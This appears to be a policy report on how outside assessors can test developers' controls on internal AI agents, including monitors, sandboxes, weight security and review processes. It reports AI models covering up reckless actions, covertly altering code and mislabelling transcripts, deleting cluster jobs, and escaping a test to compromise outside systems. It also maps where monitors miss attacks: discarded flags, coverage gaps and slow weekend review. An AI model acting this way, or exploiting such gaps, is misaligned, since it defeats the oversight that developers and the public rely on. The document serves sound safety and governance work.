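# Third-party assessment of controls on AI agents working inside AI developers

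## What the controls are and why outsiders need to see inside

AI developers use their own strongest models to write code, run experiments and help train later models. A model that uses tools to act on the developer's own research, code or infrastructure is an internal agent. Controls are measures meant to prevent or detect harm from these agents even if they are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims nobody intended. In a third-party assessment, a person or organisation outside the developer (the assessor) checks whether the controls work. The practice is new. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made the first such check from inside a developer in March 2026, at Anthropic.

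In an April 2026 risk update, Anthropic described how its staff used Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, as an internal agent. They gave it coding and research tasks that often lasted an hour or a day, and occasionally gave it "relatively sensitive internal access". They usually checked the results, because they knew the model tended to write vulnerable code and overstate research findings. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed much, but not all, of what the agent wrote and did. Company researchers read about 50 transcripts a week, each a stored record of the agent's inputs, reasoning, actions and outputs. Anthropic has since built stronger models and tightened several of these arrangements, but the basic design is the same.

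### The harms

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists ways an agent in this position could do grave damage. Several are forms of sabotage, deliberate damage to work the agent was given. The agent could do safety research slightly badly across many tasks, ruin one important project, hide a backdoor in code for later misaligned models to use, or poison the data those models train on. Another is weight exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of a model's parameters out of the developer's systems. Whoever holds the parameters can run the model without any monitoring.

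METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. This can happen entirely inside a developer's own systems. METR studied internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it highly robust against efforts to shut it down. It expected the robustness of such deployments to grow substantially within months.

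The case for controls and outside assessment does not depend on proof that a particular model is misaligned. Anthropic believed that Mythos Preview had no significant coherent misaligned goals and called it the best-aligned model it had released. It also thought the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. People let better agents do more, and Anthropic compared the model to a seasoned mountain guide, whose skill takes clients to more dangerous places than a novice could reach.

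The evidence that models are well aligned also has known gaps. Anthropic once trained a model to put flaws into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. The company's usual alignment audit missed the problem, but its monitoring caught the harmful behaviour. This was a single constructed case, but controls exist to catch cases like it. In simulated high-stakes work, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues observed frontier models covertly changing code and mislabelling transcripts to influence what happened later. An agent can also do harm without a hidden aim. Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took reckless measures to finish a difficult task and, in rare cases, appeared to cover them up.

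### The controls, in order

What an agent can do depends first on its permissions (the actions the developer authorises) and its credentials (the keys and tokens it uses to log in to other systems). Charnock and colleagues argue that developers should limit both to what the task requires, along with the data and computing power the agent can reach. Limiting computing power matters because an agent needs it to keep itself running unnoticed. Some developers also check actions individually. Google has described a policy engine that compares each proposed action with fixed rules, then allows it, blocks it or asks a user to confirm. Model weights get stricter treatment. At Anthropic, a second employee must approve a request for access to them, and the company has since reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and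 security efforts* (2026).

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits what an agent can access, even when it tries to exceed its permissions. Anthropic uses sandboxes for the actions its models take in training and evaluations. For the most autonomous internal work, it uses either a sandbox or a classifier that blocks risky actions. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave sensitive environments, so that copying several terabytes of model weights would take longer and be easier to spot. By August 2026, its computing clusters blocked outbound traffic by default. As of April, the company had tested neither the sandboxes nor the blocking classifiers for internal work against the harms described above, and it thought Mythos Preview could probably get past at least one of them.

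The remaining controls are designed on the assumption that the others will sometimes fail. A monitor is an AI model or rule set that reads agents' transcripts and flags suspicious ones. Its value depends on its coverage, the share of agent activity it reads, and its catch rate, the share of harmful transcripts shown to it that it flags. A high figure for one does not imply a high figure for the other. Using one model to watch another of similar design also raises the concern that the two could collude. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) notes that the lab it examines recognises collusion between monitor and agent as a risk.

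Monitors flag more than people can read. In April, Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of ordinary internal traffic, so a second stage of filters removed common false alarms and a summarising tool picked out the most worrying cases. For one of the two monitors, the filters discarded 95% of flags. The filters can also discard real problems. Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. A monitor flagged both incidents, but the filters discarded them, probably because Anthropic had set the filters to prioritise the most serious kinds of harm.

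Researchers read the remaining transcripts and pass on those they judge serious. Someone then reports the case on the company's internal Slack, and staff judge how much effort it deserves. They may reverse the agent's actions, look for similar ones, patch the weakness or change how they train later models. Anthropic wrote that it had not evaluated how good these investigations are at catching a misaligned model and finding a remedy. It expected them to catch blatant cases and was less sure about subtle ones.

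### Catching an agent after it has acted

Most of this reading happens after the agent's action has already taken effect. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, calls this offline monitoring. At the lab described in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, the delay between the end of an interaction and human review was around 30 minutes in cases where a delay was specified.

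Half an hour is soon enough for staff to revert bad code, but too late if model weights have already left the company. Anthropic therefore says its offline monitoring defends "against the threats that we can recover from". For other threats, it relies on measures that stop an action beforehand. After its models broke into real outside systems during security tests, the company added a classifier for test environments. The classifier blocks an attempted escape before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also extended offline monitoring to most other internal work by its frontier models.

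Part of the case for late detection is that an agent that attacks repeatedly gives the monitor repeated chances to catch it. Suppose the agent has *n* good opportunities and attacks on each, independently, with probability *p*. The chance of exactly one attack is *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1). This is highest when *p* = 1/*n*, and even this maximum falls towards 1/e, about 37%, as *n* grows. So, as Anthropic argues, the agent will more likely than not attack either never or at least twice.

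That is true, but less reassuring than it seems. In more than half of the other 63% of cases, the agent never attacks. Among agents with this value of *p* that do attack, only about 42% do so more than once, and that share would be lower for an agent that attacks more rarely. The argument holds up well for an agent that misbehaves often, but for one that seldom does, much depends on catching the first attempt.

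### Why testing the model is not enough

Until recently, outside testing covered almost none of these controls. An assessor typically received access to a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) through an API (an interface that lets programs send requests to each other), often shortly before public release. In such a test, the assessor supplies the task, tools and surroundings. The developer's permissions, sandboxes, monitors and reviewers are absent, so the result cannot show whether they work.

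METR's division into means, motive and opportunity shows where testing a model through an API falls short. Such tests give good evidence about means, such as whether a model can copy its weights or run unnoticed. If it is too weak to do either, the controls matter less. The tests give less reliable evidence about motive, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Charnock and colleagues report that during one phase of training of OpenAI's o3 model, the share of cases in which it voiced this awareness rose from 2% to over 20%. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a model capable of both deception and this awareness could appear benign in an evaluation and behave differently once deployed. The tests provide almost no evidence about opportunity, which depends on the controls.

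Charnock and colleagues say a developer could build a copy of its internal systems for outsiders to test remotely. But the assessor would struggle to verify that the copy was faithful, and it would need constant updating as models, tools and permissions changed. A copy might also leave out details that contain weaknesses. METR found several previously unknown weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring, including one it called "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure.

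Testing a model only at release can also be too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the most severe risks may arise while a model is in internal use, often long before release. It argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped an internal test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some models never reach the public, so a test triggered only by a public launch would never take place. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not plan to release "Model 2", which appears to be stronger than its Mythos models.

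### Why the developer's word is weak evidence

Developers know their own systems better than any outside assessor will. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, therefore holds that outside assessments complement internal safety work and do not replace it. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how much outsiders should believe what developers say about that work. The obvious reason for doubt, given in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), is that other industries have a poor record when companies are "checking their own homework".

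A developer can vouch in good faith for a control that isn't working. Anthropic has classifiers that are supposed to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts from the company's own report that, from May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on traffic through its human feedback platforms, where roughly 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so there was no record to review. These classifiers guard against human misuse, not internal agents, but a monitor on those agents could fail unnoticed in the same way.

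Published figures don't let readers check developers' claims for themselves. GovAI gives the example of OpenAI's finding that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged, which reveals little if employees notice only the obvious cases. Anthropic looked back through 141,006 test runs and reported three in which its models had entered real systems. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Rep. Casar complained that the company had not fully answered questions about which models and what period the review covered, or whether it could now affirm that there were no other incidents.

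Publishing more about the controls would help outsiders, but a full public account would weaken the controls. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that some of the relevant information is commercially sensitive and some could be useful to malicious actors. Anthropic also kept the details of its monitors' weak points out of the public version of its April update so that they would not appear in future models' search results and training data. An assessor could see such details in confidence and publish a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already share confidential material with financial auditors and penetration testers on similar terms.

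### Who the outsiders are, and what they do

Non-profit evaluators such as METR have done most of the early work on internal agents. Commercial firms also take part. Anthropic has engaged the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, and security companies have long experience breaking into systems with the owner's consent. Governments have their own institutes, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Auditors, in the stricter sense, check whether a company meets a standard or follows its own stated policies. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law.

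What an assessor does matters more than what type of organisation it is. An assessor can test a model by giving it tasks and studying its behaviour. It can also review a document to examine the developer's reasoning. The document is usually a risk report, in which the developer argues that the risk from its models is at a stated level. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. A good reviewer can find gaps in the argument, but much of the factual material comes from the developer.

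Inspecting a live system means running test transcripts through the deployed monitor, trying an agent's actual permissions, and talking to the people who read the monitor's flags. One METR staff member spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring in this way. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a four-month assessment in which six people will work inside OpenAI.

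A single report can mix these activities, so each of its conclusions is only as strong as the activity behind it. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models from all four developers and collected non-public information about how each monitored its agents, but it could draw on a live test of the monitoring at only one, Anthropic.

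## Turning assurances into claims that can be tested

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of monitoring for internal agents: probes that measure a model's internal activations, a model that reviews behaviour, an agent that investigates, an automated investigation, and people who respond. OpenAI says that this lets responders "intervene before incidents escalate". An outsider could not refute that summary alone. If an assessor found a group of agents that no monitor covered, or an alert that nobody read for four days, OpenAI could answer that neither finding contradicts the summary.

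The assessor rewrites the developer's assurance as a set of claims and decides in advance what result would prove each one wrong. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes designing whole assessments this way, with outsiders trying to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims. But a developer can offer claims it knows will pass the tests, so the assessor also needs a list of what could go wrong.

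### Starting from the harms

Anthropic's 2025 pilot sabotage risk report describes nine pathways by which a misaligned model could create the conditions for a later catastrophe. Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 lists eight. Both reports rate how much reassurance comes from the model's apparent goals and how much from monitoring and related safeguards.

| Pathway | Reassurance from the model's goals (same in both years) | Reassurance from safeguards, 2025 | Reassurance from safeguards, 2026 |
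|---|---|---|---|
| Poor work across much safety research | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Sabotage of a few important safety projects | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Backdoors in code for later misaligned models | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Poisoned training data for later models | Strong | Moderate | Moderate |
| Leaks of the developer's confidential information | Moderate (2025 only) | Weak | Not listed |
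| Weight exfiltration, then autonomous operation | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |
| Lasting rogue deployment inside the developer | Moderate | Weak | Weak |
| Sabotage of research at other AI developers | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Distorted advice to major governments | Strong | Moderate | Weak |

Leaks are the pathway that was removed. In 2025, Anthropic called this pathway the least well mitigated of the nine and the most likely to cause a significant incident, though it expected leaks to contribute much less to a catastrophe than more direct pathways. An assessor should probably keep a claim about leaks on the list, since the pathway's removal isn't evidence that the safeguards improved.

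Several other ratings fell. Anthropic downgraded the special security measures around model weights from a moderate source of reassurance to a weak one. It also became less sure that its researchers would limit the damage from deliberately poor work. In 2025, it thought such work was unlikely to make an experiment or safeguard take more than three times as long to implement, and in 2026 it raised that figure to four times.

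Anthropic also estimated how often an agent would have to misbehave on each pathway, and how hard the most difficult step would be. These estimates help to set the standard for each control. Staff could reverse most of the harm from targeted sabotage of safety research if they found the sabotage reasonably quickly. Anthropic thinks that catching even a low percentage of attempts would probably be enough, because staff would then search for the others. But even one successful rogue deployment could have serious consequences, so a catch rate that is ample for sabotaged research could be far too low for rogue deployments.

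### Would it try, and would it succeed?

One of Anthropic's two sets of ratings covers whether a model would try to cause harm, and the other covers whether it would succeed. Controls affect only whether it would succeed. Strengthening a sandbox does not improve the goals of the model inside it, or vice versa.

An overall statement such as "the risk is very low" does not show how much it depends on each of the reasons behind it. For the risk of poor work across safety research, Anthropic relies strongly on the model's good behaviour and only weakly on monitoring. An assessor could examine every control relevant to this risk, agree that the controls are weak, and still not know whether the risk is low, because that depends on evidence about the model.

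If six months pass without a serious alarm, perhaps no agent attempted anything harmful, or perhaps the monitor missed the attempts. To find out how good the monitor is, the assessor has to stage attempts. In a red-team control evaluation, people or models play a misaligned agent to see whether the controls would stop or notice it.

Success also depends on the agent's skill. Much of Anthropic's 2025 argument rested on evidence that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks longer than tens of minutes. If such an agent fails to escape from a sandbox, the sandbox may be good or the agent may be poor at escaping. A claim about the sandbox should therefore specify how capable an agent the sandbox is meant to contain.

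### Two schemes for choosing claims

Charnock and colleagues propose eight targets for assessment across three areas. The monitoring targets are coverage, accuracy, and what happens after something is flagged. The targets for restrictions on agents are security controls such as sandboxes, and the tools, permissions and credentials that agents hold. The alignment targets are the incentives that training creates, misaligned behaviour during use, and whether current alignment methods will still work on models three, six and twelve months away.

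They also name the material an assessor could ask for. To check coverage, the assessor could run agent activity through the live monitoring system and read the rules for routing it to stronger or weaker monitors. This is a good guide to where to look, but it does not set a pass mark. After an assessor measures "the extent to which" a developer monitors its agents, someone still has to decide whether the resulting number is good enough.

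At Apollo Research, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose six claims about monitoring. Their concern is whether the developer would notice an agent subverting a monitor and disclose the incident appropriately. The claims begin with coverage, capability and trust:

- Monitors run in all internal deployment contexts.
- If a rogue internal deployment occurred, the monitors would detect it.
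- The monitors are trusted.

The coverage claim is easy to refute, because one unmonitored context is enough. The claim would have been false for Anthropic in February 2026, when the company acknowledged that its automatic monitors did not cover every internal use. The useful follow-up question is what agents can access in the unmonitored contexts.

The capability claim is narrower than it may appear, because on METR's definition of a rogue deployment it would not cover an agent that stays in its assigned job and quietly does bad safety research. The trust claim needs the most work before anyone can test it. One version would be that a monitor flags harmful transcripts from a copy of itself as often as it flags equally subtle ones from an unrelated model; a large gap between the two rates would refute it.

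Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four further claims, about subversion. The term covers any attempt by a model to undermine its own or its successors' alignment and control mechanisms. Apollo Research thinks a developer must be able to make all four confidently to continue safely:

- Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
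- Strong evaluations and red-teaming suggest that the model has no propensity for it.
- No model ever attempted it during internal deployment.
- The developer would detect subversive reasoning.

Most of this concerns whether a model would attempt subversion. But a developer can know that no agent attempted it only if the developer would have noticed an attempt, so the claim about internal deployment is only as reliable as the developer's monitoring. In its pilot at OpenAI, Apollo Research is examining the same four points as open questions, such as whether subversion occurs during internal deployment. Open questions suit an investigation, but readers of the results will still need to know what finding would have counted against OpenAI.

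The schemes have different gaps. Charnock and colleagues do not cover the security that protects model weights, or the use of models to evaluate other models or design experiments. The Apollo Research claims on monitoring exclude containment, such as sandboxes and measures that block an action. The claims on subversion do not cover whether an attempt would succeed, or harm an agent causes through carelessness, as when Mythos Preview accidentally deleted jobs on a computing cluster.

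An assessor can reasonably use Charnock and colleagues' targets as a checklist and write the claims in Apollo Research's form, but the exact wording matters. In 2025, Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on "complex tasks". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the overall risk was low but objected that the claim did not specify which tasks counted as complex. It suggested stating the length of task on which the model would fail to cover its tracks. METR also thought Anthropic should specify which evidence was critical enough that a different result would change the conclusion.

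Early in that review, METR asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions METR expected to base its assessment on. This is a sensible step before any testing, because a developer that has agreed to the wording can't easily object afterwards that it never made the claim the assessor refuted.

### A claim about model weights

In its 2025 report, Anthropic thought it "unlikely, though not impossible" that an agent based on Opus 4, with the permissions of a typical technical employee, could exfiltrate its weights without being stopped, but it had no direct evaluations of this. It also thought its offline monitoring would more likely than not detect a failed attempt. A developer might turn this into the firmer assurance that "an attempt to copy out model weights would be noticed within a day."

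Several words need definitions first. "Model weights" could mean the weights of the newest model or of every model the developer stores. "Noticed" should mean that a person has recognised a possible attempt, because a flag is no use until someone reads it. The day should start with the agent's first unauthorised step, not the end of the transfer, and should last 24 hours, even at weekends.

For this claim, the assessor has to check the steps both before and after the monitor sees a transcript. The times and the 90% rate below are illustrative.

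| Subject | Sub-claim | Evidence needed | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access routes | The developer has listed every route by which an internal agent could read the weights and send them out. | Storage and network settings, interviews with the engineers responsible, and a search from an agent's own account | One working route that is not on the list |
| Credentials | No agent can obtain credentials that open another route, hide its identity or let it change the records. | Permission settings, records of permission changes, and tests with the credentials that agents actually hold | An agent obtains one such credential |
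| Logging | Every action on a listed route leaves a complete and accurate record within 2 hours. | Harmless test actions, and a comparison of transcripts with separate storage and network records | An action that is missing from the record, wrong in it or late |
| Coverage | A monitor reads every transcript from agents that can use a listed route, within 6 hours of the record. | A count of agent sessions from computing records, compared with the sessions the monitor read | One such session that no monitor read in time |
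| Flagging | Within another hour, the monitor and its filters pass on at least 90% of each stated type of attempt. | Test transcripts of each type, run through the monitor and filters together | A rate clearly below 90% for any type |
| Review time | A person recognises every real attempt that the filters pass on within 15 hours. | Times from past cases, and unannounced tests that include nights and weekends | A test attempt that nobody recognises in time |

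The sub-claims on routes, credentials, logging and coverage allow no exceptions, so a single counterexample refutes any of them. Failing to find one is weaker evidence, so the assessor should report the extent of the search, for example that two people looked for unlisted routes for three days and found none.

No monitor catches everything, so the developer has to state a rate, such as "would be noticed nine times in ten", rather than claim that an attempt "would be noticed". That rate also depends on the test. *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that one monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated them. The sub-claim therefore refers to stated types of attempt and requires the monitor to meet the standard on each one.

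The time limits for the separate steps also have to fit within the total. Here the record, monitor and filters may use 9 of the 24 hours, which leaves 15 for people. A good average is not enough, because the claim fails if a flag arrives on Friday evening and nobody opens it until Monday, however quickly staff work on weekdays.

Small shortfalls at each step also add up. Suppose the monitor reads 95% of the relevant transcripts in time, flags 90% of the attempts it reads, and staff recognise 90% of the flagged attempts within the limit. The developer would then notice about 77% of attempts within a day, even if every earlier step worked perfectly.

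A second alarm can make up much of the difference. If a network alarm caught 80% of the attempts that the monitor and its reviewers missed, the total would rise to about 95%. This works only if the alarm and the monitor can fail independently. An alarm that depends on the same faulty log as the monitor would miss the same attempts.

The assessor should also test the whole sequence at once. Charnock and colleagues note that some weaknesses arise at the boundaries between systems, where checking each part separately might miss them. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 report that it had evaluated parts of its automatic monitoring but had not tested it end to end.

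The assessor can run such a test without putting real weights at risk by using a harmless file of similar size under the same protection. Anthropic has in effect accepted this substitute. It wrote that its claim about how hard it is to exfiltrate weights would be in doubt if a model not substantially more capable than Opus 4.6 could exfiltrate weights "or other data of comparable scale" under comparable protection.

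Even if every sub-claim holds, staff might notice a theft without being able to stop it, so prevention needs a separate claim. If the weights take up two terabytes, copying them at 23 megabytes a second would take about a day. A limit well below that speed, applied to all routes combined, would give staff time to interrupt the copying.

### One model or the whole company

The 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, which was then Anthropic's most capable model and the one its staff used most. Assessing one model makes sense for questions about a model's goals, because even a little further training can change how it behaves. But controls belong to the company, and the same logs and reviewers may cover dozens of models.

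An assessor who looks only at the newest model can miss a special version or an older model with extensive permissions. Anthropic's broader risk report also discusses a variant of Opus 4.6 that refuses fewer requests and a model for government use. It adds a second threat, from the automation of AI research, that an assessment of sabotage alone would not address.

A company-wide claim takes more work to check, because the assessor first needs a reliable inventory of agents. It also has to account for differences between models, since a monitor that catches one agent may miss a more skilful one. Most assessments of controls should probably make claims about routes, logging and coverage that cover the whole company, and claims about flagging that apply to the most capable agent in use. Claims about a model's goals should name the model.

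The scope also has to specify which activity counts. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic, yet its monitors of agents' reasoning did not run on the security tests behind the Hugging Face incident. A high coverage figure for one category of activity can be correct but exclude the agents that matter most.

### Why every claim needs a date

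Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested OpenAI's monitoring from inside the company. They wanted to learn what fraction of agent activity the system monitored and whether agents could in principle disable or subvert it (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). The test covered only the system as it stood on and before 21 July and excluded changes already in progress. They published on 22 October, and OpenAI published its own description of the system's layers a week later. A reader who missed the July date could mistake the findings for a verdict on the system OpenAI described in October.

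Conclusions about models also go out of date. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explain in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company's conclusions describe the risk in summer 2025, mainly from Claude Opus 4. The evidence largely ends at 20 August, and the report was published on 28 October. By then Anthropic had two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, that its argument did not cover.

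A date shows when a claim was true, but readers also need to know when to stop relying on it. Anthropic's 2026 report lists events that would cast doubt on its argument. One is using a new model where a pathway clearly applies but fewer than 25 technical staff have any meaningful view of the model's behaviour. Another is a score above 60% on SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must complete a hidden harmful task alongside an ordinary one without being caught.

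The claim about weights needs similar triggers. A new storage system would reopen the sub-claim on access routes, and a new version of the monitor would reopen the sub-claim on flagging. If the developer must report such changes to the assessor, the assessor can repeat only the affected tests.

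## Agreeing on access, duration and security

Checking the claim about model weights requires several kinds of evidence, and the developer controls all of it. An assessor who wants to compare transcripts with network records, or run a test attempt on a Saturday night, should get the developer's agreement before starting, because the developer can later refuse any request the agreement does not cover.

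Much of this evidence is too sensitive to send outside the company. That is the main argument for an embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside the developer with access close to that of employees. They could in principle work from home, as remote employees do. Charnock and colleagues prefer that they work on site, partly because remote access often exposes credentials over the internet, and partly because assessors in the office can more easily ask staff questions.

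### Systems, staff and documents

Access to infrastructure, meaning the monitors, code, sandboxes and logs themselves, lets the assessor find out what a control actually does, including where it connects to other systems. METR needed this kind of access to make its discoveries about Anthropic's monitoring.

A live test can mislead because it covers one configuration on one day. The developer has good reason to label the assessor's traffic, since an unlabelled test could set off false alerts or disrupt real work. But if the people who review alerts can see the label, the test won't show how they respond to a real one. One solution is to tell only a single manager outside the review team about the test, who can call off the response before it disrupts real work.

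Staff can explain things that nobody has written down, such as which alerts people have learned to ignore. The assessor can interview them, watch them work, attend meetings, read internal messages or send a detailed questionnaire, as METR did for its Frontier Risk Report. But employees may withhold information out of loyalty or legal concerns, and some may move sensitive conversations to places the assessor can't see.

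Documents such as incident logs, permission records, board minutes and the developer's own tests of its controls help assessors decide where to look. For example, an internal report on a monitor's catch rate may show that the testers tried only weak attacks. However, a written policy describes what should happen, which may not match what happens, and the developer chooses which documents to hand over.

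Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend combining all three sources. Suppose a policy requires someone to review every serious flag within 15 hours. Reviewers may admit that weekends are slower, and the timestamps in the alert system will show how much slower. A staged attempt can show whether "reviewed" means that someone read the transcript or only closed the alert.

Assessors also need to know how the developer selected the material it gave them. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They asked how OpenAI had put together the datasets they were analysing and requested a fuller set of transcripts.

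### How much confidence the access can support

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions about a company. At higher levels, the auditor sees more and relies less on the company's word. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
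|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API, some non-public information, interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Deeper access to key systems, samples of training and testing logs, records of computing use, interviews across several teams | Problems in areas it did not sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
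| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system, process or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring the auditor relies on | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across the infrastructure, inspections at short notice, several independent audit teams | Completely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

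In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 audits to become feasible in the first half of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if companies and funders soon invested heavily in the necessary methods.

The largest change comes between AAL-2 and AAL-3. An auditor at AAL-2 can catch sloppy work and cherry-picked results, but still assumes the company is not actively deceiving it. If a developer ran unmonitored agents on a cluster it never mentioned, an AAL-2 audit could easily miss them. To find them, the auditor would have to account for the company's computing power and look for use that no declared job explains, which is technically difficult.

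The levels describe confidence about a whole company, so they don't fit a test of one control well. METR's assessment at Anthropic was as short as an AAL-1 audit, but METR tested a live monitoring system, whereas an AAL-1 auditor typically works with a model's API and a limited set of documents. The assessment supports fairly confident statements about part of the monitoring but provides little evidence about the sandboxes. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to treat one component as representative of the whole organisation. Assessors can avoid this error by stating their confidence in each claim separately.

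### How long to stay and when to come

METR agreed to a fixed three weeks at Anthropic. Fixed terms are easy to staff and budget for, which makes both sides more willing to take part. But an assessor can't tell how long the work will take until it understands the systems. METR and Redwood Research planned two days on site at OpenAI and needed six. OpenAI agreed to the extra visits, but a fixed term would not oblige a developer to do so.

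A flexible assessment ends when the assessor has met agreed criteria, such as completing every test on a list. That list can be drawn from a set of claims, each paired with the results that would refute it. The developer and assessor can also agree on a maximum length. After the assessment ends, the developer's systems will keep changing with no outside party monitoring them.

Charnock and colleagues think AI is already advancing fast enough to justify continuous assessment. A team that stays can examine a new monitor when it goes into use and check months later that an earlier repair still works. Continuous assessment requires the most staff, and few organisations have qualified people to spare. Assessors who share an office with their hosts for years may also become less independent.

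If assessments are not continuous and the developer chooses when each one happens, it may invite assessors only when it expects a good result. A regular schedule removes that choice, though staff also know in advance when to put things in order. METR designed its Frontier Risk Report exercise to recur periodically, regardless of when the companies released models.

Events such as a new model, wider permissions for agents or the failure of a control can also trigger an assessment. This focuses scarce assessors on times when risk has changed. However, many of these events are visible only to the developer, so the assessor depends on it to report them.

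Unannounced checks are the best way to see ordinary conditions, but they are difficult to arrange when visitors need vetting, devices and supervision. Charnock and colleagues doubt that such checks add much where the developer could not easily have changed what is being tested. Surprise clearly matters when measuring review times, because staff can open flags faster in a week when they expect a test.

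Brundage and colleagues suggest matching the frequency of checks to the speed of change. They would examine governance once or twice a year, review again after releases and incidents, and use continuous automated checks for settings that change quickly. For the claim about weights, an automated check could measure coverage every day, while staged attempts would be unannounced. A resident team could do both with fairly little setup because it already has laptops and accounts, and only the reviewers would need to be unaware of the staged attempts beforehand.

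### Inspectors in other industries

Nuclear plants and banks have long hosted resident inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two at each nuclear power plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, keeps examiners permanently on site at banks with assets above $500 billion.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, accepts tighter limits. Its safeguards inspectors may visit agreed "strategic points" in declared facilities, and the country's representatives may accompany them. The country must also approve each inspector, partly to protect industrial secrets. The IAEA still carries out unannounced inspections.

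These precedents show that outsiders can work inside very sensitive operations. They also suggest that an inspection can still be useful when inspectors are escorted or when the organization being inspected can reject individual inspectors. But the comparison with AI developers is weak in several respects.

The most important difference is that US nuclear inspectors and bank examiners have a right of entry under federal law, whereas AI developers host assessors voluntarily and can negotiate what the assessors can see. Assessors also have few agreed rules to check AI developers against. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what information embedded evaluators should receive or how they should report their findings.

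A reactor stays much the same from month to month, whereas an AI developer may replace both its strongest internal model and the monitor that watches it within the same quarter. Nuclear inspectors can also detect theft by measuring material and comparing it with the records. A similar check would not detect stolen model weights, because copying them leaves the original in place.

### The developer's concerns

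A developer that lets assessors in takes real risks, and some of the protections against them also weaken the assessment.

The obvious worry is that assessors will learn trade secrets. An assessor testing a monitor may overhear a conversation about a new training method, or learn how engineers solve a problem that rivals are stuck on. The developer can limit assessors' accounts to what the work requires, seat them away from unrelated teams, and bar them from joining a competitor for a set period afterwards. Charnock and colleagues argue that with strict enough terms, assessors could be less likely than employees to carry secrets to a competitor, since employees may be free to move there directly.

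Companies need physical and technical measures against leaks and stolen credentials. Assessors can use company laptops with two-factor authentication, under accounts that the company logs and can revoke immediately. Escorts can accompany them in the most sensitive areas. Staff can check assessors' notes before the notes leave the building, and the contract can forbid copies outside the building. Courts already protect source code in patent cases in a similar way. Experts read the code on the owner's secured computers and take no copies away, and each inspection is logged.

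Logging can show the developer which tests are coming. Brundage and colleagues want secure test environments that also prevent the developer from observing or influencing the tests. A reasonable compromise would be for a separate security team to hold the logs and open them only if it suspects misuse.

Legal exposure is harder to remove, because a court may demand the assessor's records, which may show that a monitor failed after the developer had publicly vouched for it. A US court made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. The contract can require the assessor to warn the developer of such a demand, where the law allows, and to ask the court for confidential treatment. It can also include a safe harbour, which is the developer's promise not to sue the assessor over good-faith testing within the agreed scope.

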